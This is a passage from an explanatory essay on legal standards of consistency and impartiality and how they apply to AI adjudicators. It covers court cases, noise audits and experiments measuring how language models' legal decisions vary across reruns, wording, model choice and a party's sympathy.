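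The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning extended beyond employment. The village in Olech had a clear standard, 15 feet, so a departure was easy to see. Other decisions rest on many subjective judgments about individuals, and the Court called unequal treatment in those decisions "an accepted consequence of the discretion granted". It gave the example of a traffic officer on a highway where everybody speeds. Unless the officer chose by race or sex, a driver who gets the only ticket has no claim, even if the officer had no reason to choose that driver.

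The agency's fourteen-day deadline is a clear standard, like the 15 feet. A promise of "a fair partial refund" calls for judgment, so under the reasoning in Engquist, Tariq would find it hard to complain that he got 20 percent and Anna got 30. That reasoning is weaker for a machine. An officer can't stop every speeder, and a manager may know things about colleagues that are hard to put into words, but an AI adjudicator can process every file. If its refunds vary because the server was busy, the variation reflects no judgment about either buyer and is quite different from the discretion the Court had in mind.

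The word "intentionally" is an obstacle for Tariq under either kind of rule. A village official knows that she is asking for 33 feet, but a court has no established way of finding an intention in a model, and the agency's staff may not know about the difference. If an auditor reports it and they keep the system running, a court can at least examine that human choice.

### Unwarranted disparity in sentencing

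Federal sentencing law addresses noise more directly. Under the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, a judge must consider "the need to avoid unwarranted sentence disparities" among defendants with similar records who are guilty of similar conduct. This duty applies at every federal sentencing, and nobody has to prove a bad motive. A defendant can cite the sentences of comparable offenders, and an appeals court can order a new sentencing if it finds the sentence unreasonable. The law doesn't require equal sentences, however, because judges weigh disparity against other factors. Congress commissioned sentencing guidelines to reduce disparity, but they have been advisory since 2005.

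Marmor's second robber, who got 12 years when an equally guilty man got 10, would have an argument here, though it might not succeed. The same aim makes sense for an AI adjudicator, and its operator can pursue it more directly than Congress could. The operator can measure how much repeated decisions on the same file vary, set a limit, and withdraw any version that exceeds it.

### Judging one's own cause

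The doctrines of impartiality concern the decider rather than the pattern of decisions. The oldest is that no one may judge their own case. It applies when a judge is a party to the case or stands to gain from the result, and the complainant has to prove only that the interest exists, not that it influenced the judge. The remedy is *recusal*, the judge's withdrawal from the case, or a fresh decision by someone else if the judge has already ruled. In 1852 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, set aside the Lord Chancellor's rulings in favor of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him.

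American courts adopted this rule for judges with a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in a case. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution also required a judge with no money at stake to withdraw. A jury had awarded $50 million against Massey. While the appeal was pending, Massey's chief executive spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to West Virginia's highest court, according to FIRE's *Caperton v. Massey*. Benjamin won, repeatedly refused to withdraw, and joined the majority that reversed the verdict.

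The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that Benjamin should have stepped aside because the probability of bias was too high. It did not decide whether he was actually biased. The Campaign Legal Center's *Caperton v. Massey* quotes the Court's explanation that a serious risk of bias exists when someone with a stake had a "significant and disproportionate influence in placing the judge on the case". The West Virginia court then reheard the appeal without Benjamin and reversed the verdict again. A recusal rule gives a party a decision-maker without a stake, but it doesn't guarantee a different result.

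A ban on judging one's own case can apply to AI because it depends on interests and appointments, which anyone can examine from outside. The model has no financial stake, but the shop that chose it, wrote its instructions and pays for it will lose money if Tariq wins. The shop has more control over the decider than Massey's chief executive had. Replacing the judge would take more than handing the case to another copy of the same model with the same instructions. A model that grades its own work raises a related concern, which researchers test by experiment.

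### The appearance of bias

A judge with no financial stake may still look partial. English courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer who had considered the facts would see a "real possibility" of bias. This test comes from Porter v. Magill (2001), which arose from a scandal over the sale of public housing in Westminster, London. The district auditor, John Magill, had announced provisional findings against council leaders at a press conference, and they argued that he had prejudged the case. The House of Lords criticized the press conference but held that the observer would not see a real possibility of bias. When such a complaint succeeds, the decision-maker is disqualified and a court can quash any decision already made.

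The European Court of Human Rights applies two tests under Article 6 of the European Convention, which guarantees an impartial tribunal. Under the *subjective test*, the court considers the personal conviction of a particular judge, and presumes the judge is impartial until someone proves otherwise. Under the *objective test*, it considers whether the tribunal offered enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about its impartiality. In Piersack v. Belgium (1982), the court found a violation without needing evidence of prejudice, because the presiding judge had earlier headed the section of the prosecutor's office that handled the case.

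In Kyprianou v. Cyprus (2005), the European Court of Human Rights found that a Cypriot court had failed both tests of impartiality. Three judges had convicted a lawyer of contempt and sent him to prison for five days. The offense was against the judges themselves, and they had written that they felt personally insulted. The European court can award compensation for a violation, but it leaves overturning the judgment to the country's own courts.

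A court can apply the objective test to an AI adjudicator by asking who trained and configured the system, whether a party to the dispute could alter it, and whether anyone independent checks the results. The observer standard in Porter v. Magill also applies, but only if operators disclose their test results. An observer learns nothing about bias from a politely worded refusal, but would see a real possibility of it on learning that the system refunds Anna 75% of the time and Tariq 65%.

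It is unclear what the subjective test would examine in a model, because courts don't know how to establish a model's personal conviction, if it has one. There is also less reason to presume that a model is impartial. Federal judges in the United States swear to administer justice "without respect to persons", and a judge who breaks that promise can face discipline or removal. An operator could copy the oath into a model's prompt, but testers would still have to measure its effect. Discipline has to fall on the people who deploy the system, and it seems fair to expect test results from them even though a judge would be presumed impartial.

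### McCleskey v. Kemp

Proof is hardest to find when the decider gives no sign of partiality and only the pattern of decisions looks wrong. Warren McCleskey, a Black man, was sentenced to death in Georgia in 1978 for killing a white police officer during the robbery of a furniture store. He argued that race had influenced his sentence, and relied on a study by David Baldus and two colleagues of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) gives these figures from it:

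| Defendant and victim | Prosecutors sought death | Sentenced to death |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendant, white victim | 70% | 22% |
| White defendant, white victim | 32% | 8% |
| White defendant, Black victim | 19% | 3% |
| Black defendant, Black victim | 15% | 1% |

Black defendants as a whole received death sentences less often than white ones, 4% against 7%, because most of them had Black victims. The race of the victim made the larger difference. Some cases with white victims may have been worse in other ways, so Baldus used *regression*, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. After adjustment for 39 nonracial factors, killing a white person multiplied the odds of a death sentence by 4.3. (The opinions say "4.3 times as likely", but odds aren't probabilities. If the risk with a Black victim were 10%, multiplying the odds by 4.3 would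 raise it to about 32%.)

The gap was widest in moderately severe cases, such as McCleskey's, where juries had a real choice. Defendants in those cases received death sentences 34% of the time when the victim was white and 14% of the time when the victim was Black.

The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid and still ruled against McCleskey, by five votes to four. To win under the Equal Protection Clause, he had to prove that the decision-makers *in his own case* had acted with a discriminatory purpose. Justice Lewis Powell's majority opinion gave several reasons why statistics couldn't prove this:

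- Hundreds of different juries had produced the pattern, so it revealed no single decider's policy. Powell contrasted this with an employer, whose decisions over time are all its own.
- Juries may weigh countless facts about a crime and a defendant, with no common standard for comparing them. The appeals court had put it more bluntly, saying that there are "no exact duplicates" in capital cases.
- The state had no practical way to rebut the figures, because the law forbids calling jurors to testify about their motives.
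- Discretion is essential to criminal justice, so the Court wanted "exceptionally clear proof" that someone had abused it.

McCleskey also argued that the risk of racial influence made his sentence cruel and unusual punishment. The majority found the risk too small to matter constitutionally. It worried that accepting his argument would invite challenges based on any irrelevant trait, even a defendant's looks, and said that the argument should be made to legislatures instead.

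Justice William Brennan's dissent started from the risk that race had affected McCleskey's sentence. If 34 of every 100 comparable defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, and only 14 would have been had their victims been Black, then race made the difference for 20 of the 34, or 59%. It was therefore more likely than not that McCleskey's jury would have spared him had his victim been Black.

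Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991, and Powell later told his biographer that he would change his vote. The Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp* (2022) recounts critics' further objection that courts routinely accepted such statistics in other cases, including housing and employment. California's legislature took up Powell's invitation in 2020 with a law that lets defendants rely on statistical disparities without proving intent.

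### When the single case can be rerun

Much of Powell's reasoning depends on facts about juries that aren't true of an AI adjudicator. If one version of a model decided every case, the pattern in the decisions would come from a single decider, and by Powell's own comparison with an employer, it would be evidence of that decider's policy. A tester can also create an otherwise identical case by copying Tariq's file and changing only the name. Jury secrecy rules don't prevent anyone from examining the system, although a model's account of its own motives would be poor evidence.

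McCleskey's expert hurt his case by admitting that the study described an average effect and couldn't determine what happened in any one case. Rerunning Tariq's file with a different name also avoids this limitation, because it measures the name's effect on that file. The operator must have kept the version, settings and evidence used in the original decision, and the tester must also try harmless edits to compare their effects with the name's.

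Even then, noise can leave the single decision in doubt. Suppose a tester runs the file 1,000 times under each name and confirms that the system refuses Tariq 35% of the time and Anna 25%. That is good evidence of an irrelevant-party effect, but Tariq was refused only once and wants to know whether his name was the reason. If the name never works in his favor, it made the difference in 10 of every 35 refusals, or 29%. If it sometimes helps him, the share is higher, but the tester can't tell from the runs by how much. On this evidence, Tariq couldn't prove that he would more likely than not have received a refund as Anna. Brennan's figure for McCleskey was twice as high, even though it came from comparing different crimes. Rerunning the file settles an individual case only when the name changes the answer nearly every time.

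Tariq would also still have to prove purpose. Under the cases that Powell followed, a decision-maker discriminates purposefully only by acting at least partly "because of" a person's group, not merely "in spite of" the effect on it. A party swap shows what caused a result but doesn't establish anyone's purpose, so Tariq could prove that the name mattered and still lose. Brennan asked how much risk the system as a whole creates. That question suits a machine better because it doesn't require a state of mind and an auditor can answer it with a number.

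Powell's worry about endless challenges still partly applies. Testing another trait is easy, and a tester who tries 100 traits that have no effect should expect about five to look statistically significant by chance. An auditor can limit these false positives by choosing the traits in advance and repeating any test that shows a difference.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The doctrines so far mostly let someone challenge a decision after it is made. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead imposes duties in advance on those who build and use certain systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. In education, these include deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. In justice, they include helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to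 a case. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also listed if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

A tool that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. The supplier of a system that drafts awards might claim this exception, though applying the law to the facts of a dispute is hard to describe as preparation. An engine that scores school exams, like the one in Texas, would clearly fall within the education category if a European school system used it. A shop's refund tool is probably not on the high-risk list, and the EU regulates content moderation mainly through a separate law, the Digital Services Act.

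The Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- examine training and testing data for possible biases, and take steps to correct them;
- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- design the system so that people can oversee it and override its output;
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies.

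An organization that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A log of events may not be enough to rerun a case, and a school that deletes its logs after six months may have no records left to examine if a student complains later.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This helps auditors, who need to know people's ethnicity to compare error rates between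 ethnic groups.

Once the duties apply, authorities will be able to order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). People will also be able to complain to a regulator and demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The Act doesn't entitle a student to a new grade if another student got a better one for the same answer. It also doesn't prescribe a party swap or set a maximum noise floor, so a provider has to decide which tests would show that its system is consistent enough.

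## Giving the same case to many deciders, or to one decider many times

The most direct way to measure noise is to give several people the same case and compare their answers. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a *noise audit* in their book *Noise* (2021). An auditor can run one without knowing the right answer. If one judge sentences a defendant to three years and another sentences him to eight, the sentences differ by five years regardless of which sentence he deserved.

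The book splits the variation into three parts. *Level noise* is a difference in overall severity, as when one judge's sentences run longer than another's in case after case. *Pattern noise* is a lasting difference in how judges react to particular cases. One may be hard on fraud and easy on drug offenses while a colleague does the reverse, so their averages match even though they disagree about most defendants. *Occasion noise* is the difference between what a judge decides today and what the same judge would have decided on another day. If an auditor measures each part as a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average), the squares add up:

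total² = level² + pattern² + occasion²

Suppose level noise is two years, pattern noise three and occasion noise one. Total noise is then the square root of 14, or about 3.7 years. If training gave every judge the same average severity, it would remove all the level noise, but the total would fall only to about 3.2 years.

To separate pattern noise from occasion noise, the auditor has to give each judge the same case twice, but a judge who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it.

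### Fifty judges and one set of files

In 1974, the trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont, ran a noise audit on themselves. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reported the results. Fifty judges received thirty presentence reports by mail, five a week. A presentence report is the file on the crime and the offender that a probation officer prepares for the judge. Twenty of the reports came from real, ordinary cases, with names, places and dates altered. Judges wrote down the sentence they would impose on each defendant.

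The table below shows the spread of sentences in four of those cases, leaving out fines and any probation added to a prison term. Between 39 and 49 sentences were counted in each case, so the two "twelfth" columns mark off roughly the harshest and mildest quarters.

| Offense | Most severe | Twelfth most severe | Median | Twelfth least severe | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 8 years | 3 years |
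| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 7½ years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | Probation |
| Transporting stolen securities | 3 years | 6 months | Probation | Probation | Probation |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. They still disagreed in 12 cases after Partridge and Eldridge set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences.

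Almost every judge was severe in some cases and lenient in others, compared with colleagues, so the spread did not come from a few harsh judges and a few soft ones. Level noise was a minor part of it. The rest was pattern noise or occasion noise, but the two can't be separated because every judge sentenced each defendant only once. Partridge and Eldridge looked for something that would explain which judges were severe in which cases, and found nothing. Experienced judges disagreed as much as new ones, and differences between districts were small compared with the differences within them.

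Judges may take less care when sentencing on paper than in court, because nobody's liberty is at stake, and this would exaggerate the disagreement. But the experiment also removed a source of variation, since similar defendants normally get reports from different probation officers. Partridge and Eldridge doubted that the lack of real consequences mattered much, since judges with at least five years' experience disagreed about as widely on familiar crimes. Parole would have narrowed the gaps between sentences somewhat. In the extortion case, the earliest parole dates ranged from one year to six years and eight months.

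### Asking one model again

A language model has no memory of earlier runs unless someone supplies it, so an auditor can measure its occasion noise by sending it the same case file again.

Courts tolerate very little visible chance in judges' decisions. The Virginia Supreme Court removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody case by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) compare leading models to him in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*. They used a model to condense each of 500 federal appeals in which one judge had dissented into five paragraphs with the names changed. Then they asked three other models which party should win each case, repeating the question twenty times per model at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

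These percentages are easy to misread because a question counts as unstable whether its runs split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. Two random runs would disagree about 10% of the time in the first case and half the time in the second. Twenty runs can also miss rare reversals. If a model gives the minority answer in 2% of runs, all twenty will agree about two-thirds of the time.

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair gave the same arguments different weight. Many of these appeals are probably the kind of decision Marmor described, where the reasons don't settle the result. The more stable model was also no more accurate. GPT-4o was unstable on four times as many questions as Claude 3.5, but it agreed with the real court in 54% of runs, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5.

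All three models are now out of date. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 eight versions of a dispute about which state's law governs damages after a car accident, and ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer, as the experiment defined it, all 200 times, and so did Gemini 3 Pro. Even after 25 matching runs, a model could still give the other answer up to 11% of the time on any one version, so the noise floor may be above zero. In their earlier *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran had GPT-4o decide a war-crimes appeal with 100 different seeds, then repeated the experiment later with the same seeds. The outcome changed for 24 of them, although GPT-4o followed precedent about as often as before.

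Consistency depends on the kind of case as well as the model. The car accident had an answer built into the experiment, whereas Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose appeals that had divided real judges. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test that ran each legal task 1,000 times on four GPT and Claude models. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the result matched. Consistency was 97 to 100% on multiple-choice questions but 17 to 61% on complex legal analysis. It rose to 62 to 92% when the analysis tasks were shorter and had fewer parts. The refund shop might therefore get more consistent answers by asking separately whether the laptop arrived damaged and whether the buyer complained in time.

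Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, found the same dependence on the case when models chose the better of two chatbot answers. Four models each judged the same comparisons ten times at temperature 0. On one standard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Gemini's changes all came from about one comparison in eight, and on those its verdict flipped roughly 40% of the time. If a shop published one noise floor for its whole caseload, easy refunds would lower the figure and hide a group like this, so buyers with borderline claims need a separate figure for those claims.

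### Changing only the wording

Anna and Tariq would never describe the same crack in the same words, so an adjudicator's answer also has to stay the same when the wording changes. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each reworded 2,000 ways, and the answers varied with the wording. Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, accept that result but deny that it counts against AI judges in general. They recommend a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into fixed categories instead of composing an answer. They report that Arbitrus, a classifier they built, was perfectly consistent in a smaller version of Choi's test. Because Arbitrus is their own product, someone with no stake in it needs to repeat the test. Even if the result held up, consistency alone wouldn't show that Arbitrus's answers are right.

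Other researchers have tested *decision models*, similar programs that return a probability for each possible answer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), researchers sent 50 questions twice to five decision models. Four repeated every choice, and the fifth repeated 96% of its choices. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one of these models, Jev, changed its verdict at least once in five passes on 2.9% of the items in a chemistry grading set. Every change occurred where Jev's average probability was within ten points of 50%, so an operator could identify in advance the decisions that might change and send them to a person. Luna, a language model that did similar grading, gave consistent verdicts on 71 of 82 items. None of these repeat tests changed the wording, so they don't show whether Choi's problem affects decision models.

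Language models seem to be getting less sensitive to wording. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) measured how often superficial changes altered a model's choice between fixed answers. Adding social media filler words, or conversational particles from several varieties of English, changed about 12% of a Llama model's verdicts. Comparable changes altered about 2% of a GPT model's verdicts, and newer or larger models were generally more consistent. An auditor who replaces Anna's message with one in Tariq's style needs to know, as a baseline, how often superficial changes alter the model's verdicts.

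### Different models on the same case

The choice of model can change far more decisions than rerunning or rewording a case. In Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract when a more profitable offer arrived and compensation would leave the other side no worse off. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breach 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All five models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, so arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. Rizner suggests that the models have different normative guardrails.

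In the language of a noise audit, that 96-point gap is level noise between models. The models also showed pattern noise. When the researchers told each model to act as the client's attorney, Opus 4.1 advised breach 24.4 points more often, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised it 21 points less often, and GPT-5 stayed at 100%. Rizner works for Filevine, a legal technology company. The models were giving advice rather than deciding disputes, and a model that advises breach wouldn't necessarily rule for the party who committed one. Even so, a company that picks a model for its price or speed may unknowingly be choosing an approach to contracts as well.

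Rerunning one model reveals none of this, however many seeds the tester uses. Ayyagari checked 15 expectations that one chatbot would rank above another. Twelve held in every rerun of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held for every model used as a judge.

Running one model with a hundred seeds is therefore not equivalent to asking a hundred judges. Posner and Saran accept this criticism, which they credit to Choi, and agree that repeated runs are like repeated answers from the same individual. They used the runs to estimate GPT-5's average response, which is legitimate, but more runs would only make that estimate more precise and would provide no information about other models. When Posner and Saran tried seven other models on the car accident case, the share of legally correct answers ranged from 50% to 100%.

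Comparisons between a model and a group of judges have the same weakness. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study listed by the University of Haifa, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. This is expected because differences among 123 people include level, pattern and occasion noise, while runs of one model with one prompt can differ only through occasion noise. A fairer comparison would compare one model's reruns with one judge's repeated decisions, or many models with many judges.

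The Haifa study also found that every model came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and suggested that models can be more accurate. It acknowledged that nobody knows the correct sentence and called the average a conservative benchmark. But coming closer to the average than the judges do is easy. Suppose the judges' sentences average eight years with a standard deviation of three. A machine that always outputs "ten years" without reading the file misses the average by two years, less than the typical judge. And if the judges as a group are too lenient, a model that matches their average is too.

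### How many runs a test needs

If a system favors the claimant in a share p of runs on the same file, two runs will reach different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). When p is 90%, the noise floor, or baseline rate of disagreement, is 18%.

Against noise like this, detecting a small change takes a surprising number of runs. Suppose the shop's old version refunds a file 60% of the time, and an auditor wants to know whether the new version has fallen to 58%. The standard approximation for the number of runs per version is

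n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.58, n is about 9,500. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would require only about 385, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the required number.

An auditor who ran one file nineteen thousand times would learn a great deal about that file but nothing about the rest of the caseload. To learn about the caseload, the auditor has to spread the runs over many files. Ayyagari had this problem with chatbot rankings, where between two and seven of every nine neighboring positions were too close to separate, depending on which model was the judge. The main cause was the limited number of test questions, and rerunning the judge more often wouldn't have helped.

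### Majority voting

An operator can reduce noise by running each case several times and adopting the majority result. If the system favors the claimant in 90% of runs, a five-run majority does so in 99.1% of cases, and two such majorities disagree only about 1.7% of the time. Voting helps much less when the model is nearly undecided:

| Chance of a refund in one run | Two single runs disagree | Two five-run majorities disagree | Two 101-run majorities disagree |
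|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18% | 1.7% | Almost never |
| 70% | 42% | 27% | Almost never |
| 55% | 49.5% | 48% | 26% |

The slow improvement in the last row can hide a serious harm. Suppose Anna and Tariq submit the same file, but because of their names the system refunds Anna in 55% of runs and Tariq in 45%, a gap of ten points. If the shop decides each case by the majority of 101 runs, Anna gets her refund about 84% of the time and Tariq about 16%, so the gap grows to about 69 points. Each buyer's result has become more repeatable, so a shop that tracked only its noise floor would record an improvement.

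Voting can also hide the effect of a name. If the system refunds Anna in 75% of runs and Tariq in 65%, a majority vote over 101 runs refunds both almost every time, and the gap shrinks to about a tenth of a percentage point. This helps Tariq here, but the name still influences every run and could decide a closer case. A tester should therefore compare single runs as well as the final votes.

Turning off random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of models that rate text, found low agreement between identical runs. When the researchers turned off sampling so that the model would always give the same rating, its ratings agreed less well with human judgments.

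### The same mistake for everyone

Voting removes disagreement, but the majority can still be wrong. If a model misreads a refund rule in 70% of runs, a majority vote over 101 runs will produce the same misreading nearly every time.

GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on some cases even without voting. In half of Posner and Saran's versions of the car accident, the governing rule required applying the law of the state where the accident happened. GPT-4.1 never followed this rule, and its noise floor on those cases was zero. Posner and Saran suspect that it always applied the law of the state where both parties lived, regardless of the rule. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test on contracts, catches such errors by counting the items a model gets right every time separately from those it gives the same wrong label every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each of 30 items twelve times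 and got 21 right every time.

Deciders can also agree on an answer where no single answer is correct. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam to three trained examiners and 26 language models to grade. All of them had the same question, model answer and official grading regulation. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among a panel of three leading models.

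Most of that difference came from essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. The regulation doesn't specify how to mark such essays. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third, stricter examiner gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the 6-to-8 range, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. This pattern held across model sizes, prices and vendors. A testing body that chooses whichever model agrees best with its examiners on average will tend to exclude the strict reading without discussing it.

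A single reading is arguably fairer to the candidates than a lottery between 2 points and 7, but nobody with authority over the exam chose that reading. The bar council could legitimately settle the matter by amending the regulation to adopt either reading.

Uniform error does more damage when many institutions buy the same system. A lender that alone uses a foolish criterion mostly hurts its own business, because the applicants it rejects can go elsewhere. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A good applicant who tries all ten has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten lenders use the same model, each still wrongly rejects 10%, but now the same people can't borrow from any of them. The rejections may even fall equally on every ethnic group, in which case a standard check for discrimination would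 find nothing.

Parties to a dispute usually can't switch to another adjudicator, so a uniform error harms them differently. If the model wrongly excludes cracked hinges, every buyer with a cracked hinge loses. But one shared mistake is easier to correct than the separate habits of fifty judges. Kieffaber et al. hold that a judge's highest aim is "amendable consistency", and a single model can offer that if somebody notices the mistake and has the power to fix it.

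The shop could assign cases at random among several models, so that no single misreading affected everyone, but then Anna and Tariq might get different answers to the same claim. Using one model for first decisions and a different decider for appeals would avoid that. A person would be safer for appeals than a second model, because 26 models failed to reproduce a reading that one examiner in three had adopted.

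## Experiments that make one party more sympathetic

Rerunning a file shows how much a decider's answers vary, but to find out what the answers depend on, researchers have to change something in the file and check whether the answers change. Several experiments on judges have varied both the law and how likable a party is, and researchers have since given some of the same cases to language models.

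### Varying the law and the party separately

In a *factorial design*, researchers pick two or more features of a case, write two versions of each, and test every combination. Two features give four versions of the case (a 2 × 2 design), and three give eight. Because the law and the party vary independently, researchers can measure the effect of each separately.

Suppose the refund shop tests its adjudicator on claims made within the fourteen days and claims made too late, each from a polite buyer and a furious one. After many runs it has these refund rates:

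| | Polite buyer | Furious buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in time | 95% | 93% |
| Claim late | 30% | 6% |

Claims made before the deadline succeed 94% of the time on average and late ones 18%, a difference of 76 points. Polite buyers average 62.5% and furious ones 49.5%, a difference of 13 points, though manner should make no difference. The gap is 24 points for late claims but only 2 points for claims made in time. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. A shop that tested only claims made in time would have found almost no effect of manner. Small experiments often miss interactions, because detecting a difference between two gaps takes about four times as many runs as detecting an overall gap of the same size.

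Each judge decides one version of the case, chosen at random, because a judge who saw two versions would notice what had changed. Researchers then compare the groups' decisions.

### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The real defendant, Momčilo Perišić, had led the Yugoslav army's general staff and supported Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting their crimes. The only legal question for the judges was whether prosecutors had to prove that the defendant had "specifically directed" his support toward the crimes.

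About half the judges received a precedent in which the tribunal had held that no such proof was necessary, which supported the conviction. The rest received one with the opposite holding, which supported reversal. Neither precedent was binding, though judges usually give such decisions weight. Spamann and Klöhn also replaced Perišić with one of two invented men, who differed in ways that were irrelevant to the question of law. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

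The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted in a survey that the precedent would have more influence than the defendant. None of the judges' written reasons mentioned what kind of man the defendant was. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) compared 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students followed the precedent and were not influenced by the defendant.

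Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o this appeal in the 100 runs mentioned earlier, 25 for each of the four versions. The table shows how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction in each group. The percentages follow from the comparisons between groups in *Judge AI*.

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
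| Horvat (sympathetic) | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges' leniency toward Horvat came almost entirely from the versions in which the precedent supported conviction. They also upheld his conviction twice as often when the precedent favored him as when it went against him, which neither the law nor sympathy would explain. Each percentage for the judges is based on about eight people, so that result may be due to chance. In a regression on all four versions, the judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold Vuković's conviction than Horvat's, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 8 to 61.

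A much larger experiment supports the general finding. In *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), 299 judges from seven countries decided a similar appeal and also chose a prison sentence. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, which was estimated to be smaller than the effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant.

### Trying to make GPT-4o sympathetic

Law and sympathy conflict most sharply when the precedent supports Horvat's conviction. In that case, most judges reversed the conviction, while GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. But GPT-4o did not strictly follow precedent. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld 76% of convictions, perhaps because appeals courts usually uphold the decisions they review. There were also too few runs to rule out a moderate sympathy effect. In the two versions with a precedent for reversal, sympathy could have helped Horvat by as much as 16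 points undetected.

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges:

- They told it to take sympathy into account, as real judges often do. Its opinions then mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work and dismissed it as irrelevant. There was still no sympathy effect, and the effect of precedent disappeared.
- They asked it to predict the votes of 25 judges. It predicted 18 votes to uphold in three versions and 17 in the fourth.
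- They gave it Lon Fuller's 1949 story about trapped explorers who kill and eat a companion, in which five fictional judges reach conflicting conclusions. Asked how those judges would decide Horvat's appeal, GPT-4o predicted two votes to uphold, two to reverse and one abstention. But when Posner and Saran told it to adopt each judge's philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.
- They asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, and a sympathy effect appeared. Posner and Saran describe this as bringing GPT-4o closer to the judges, but by their own account it endorsed the *sympathetic* man's conviction more often, which is the reverse of what the judges did. One significant result among half a dozen prompts could also be chance.

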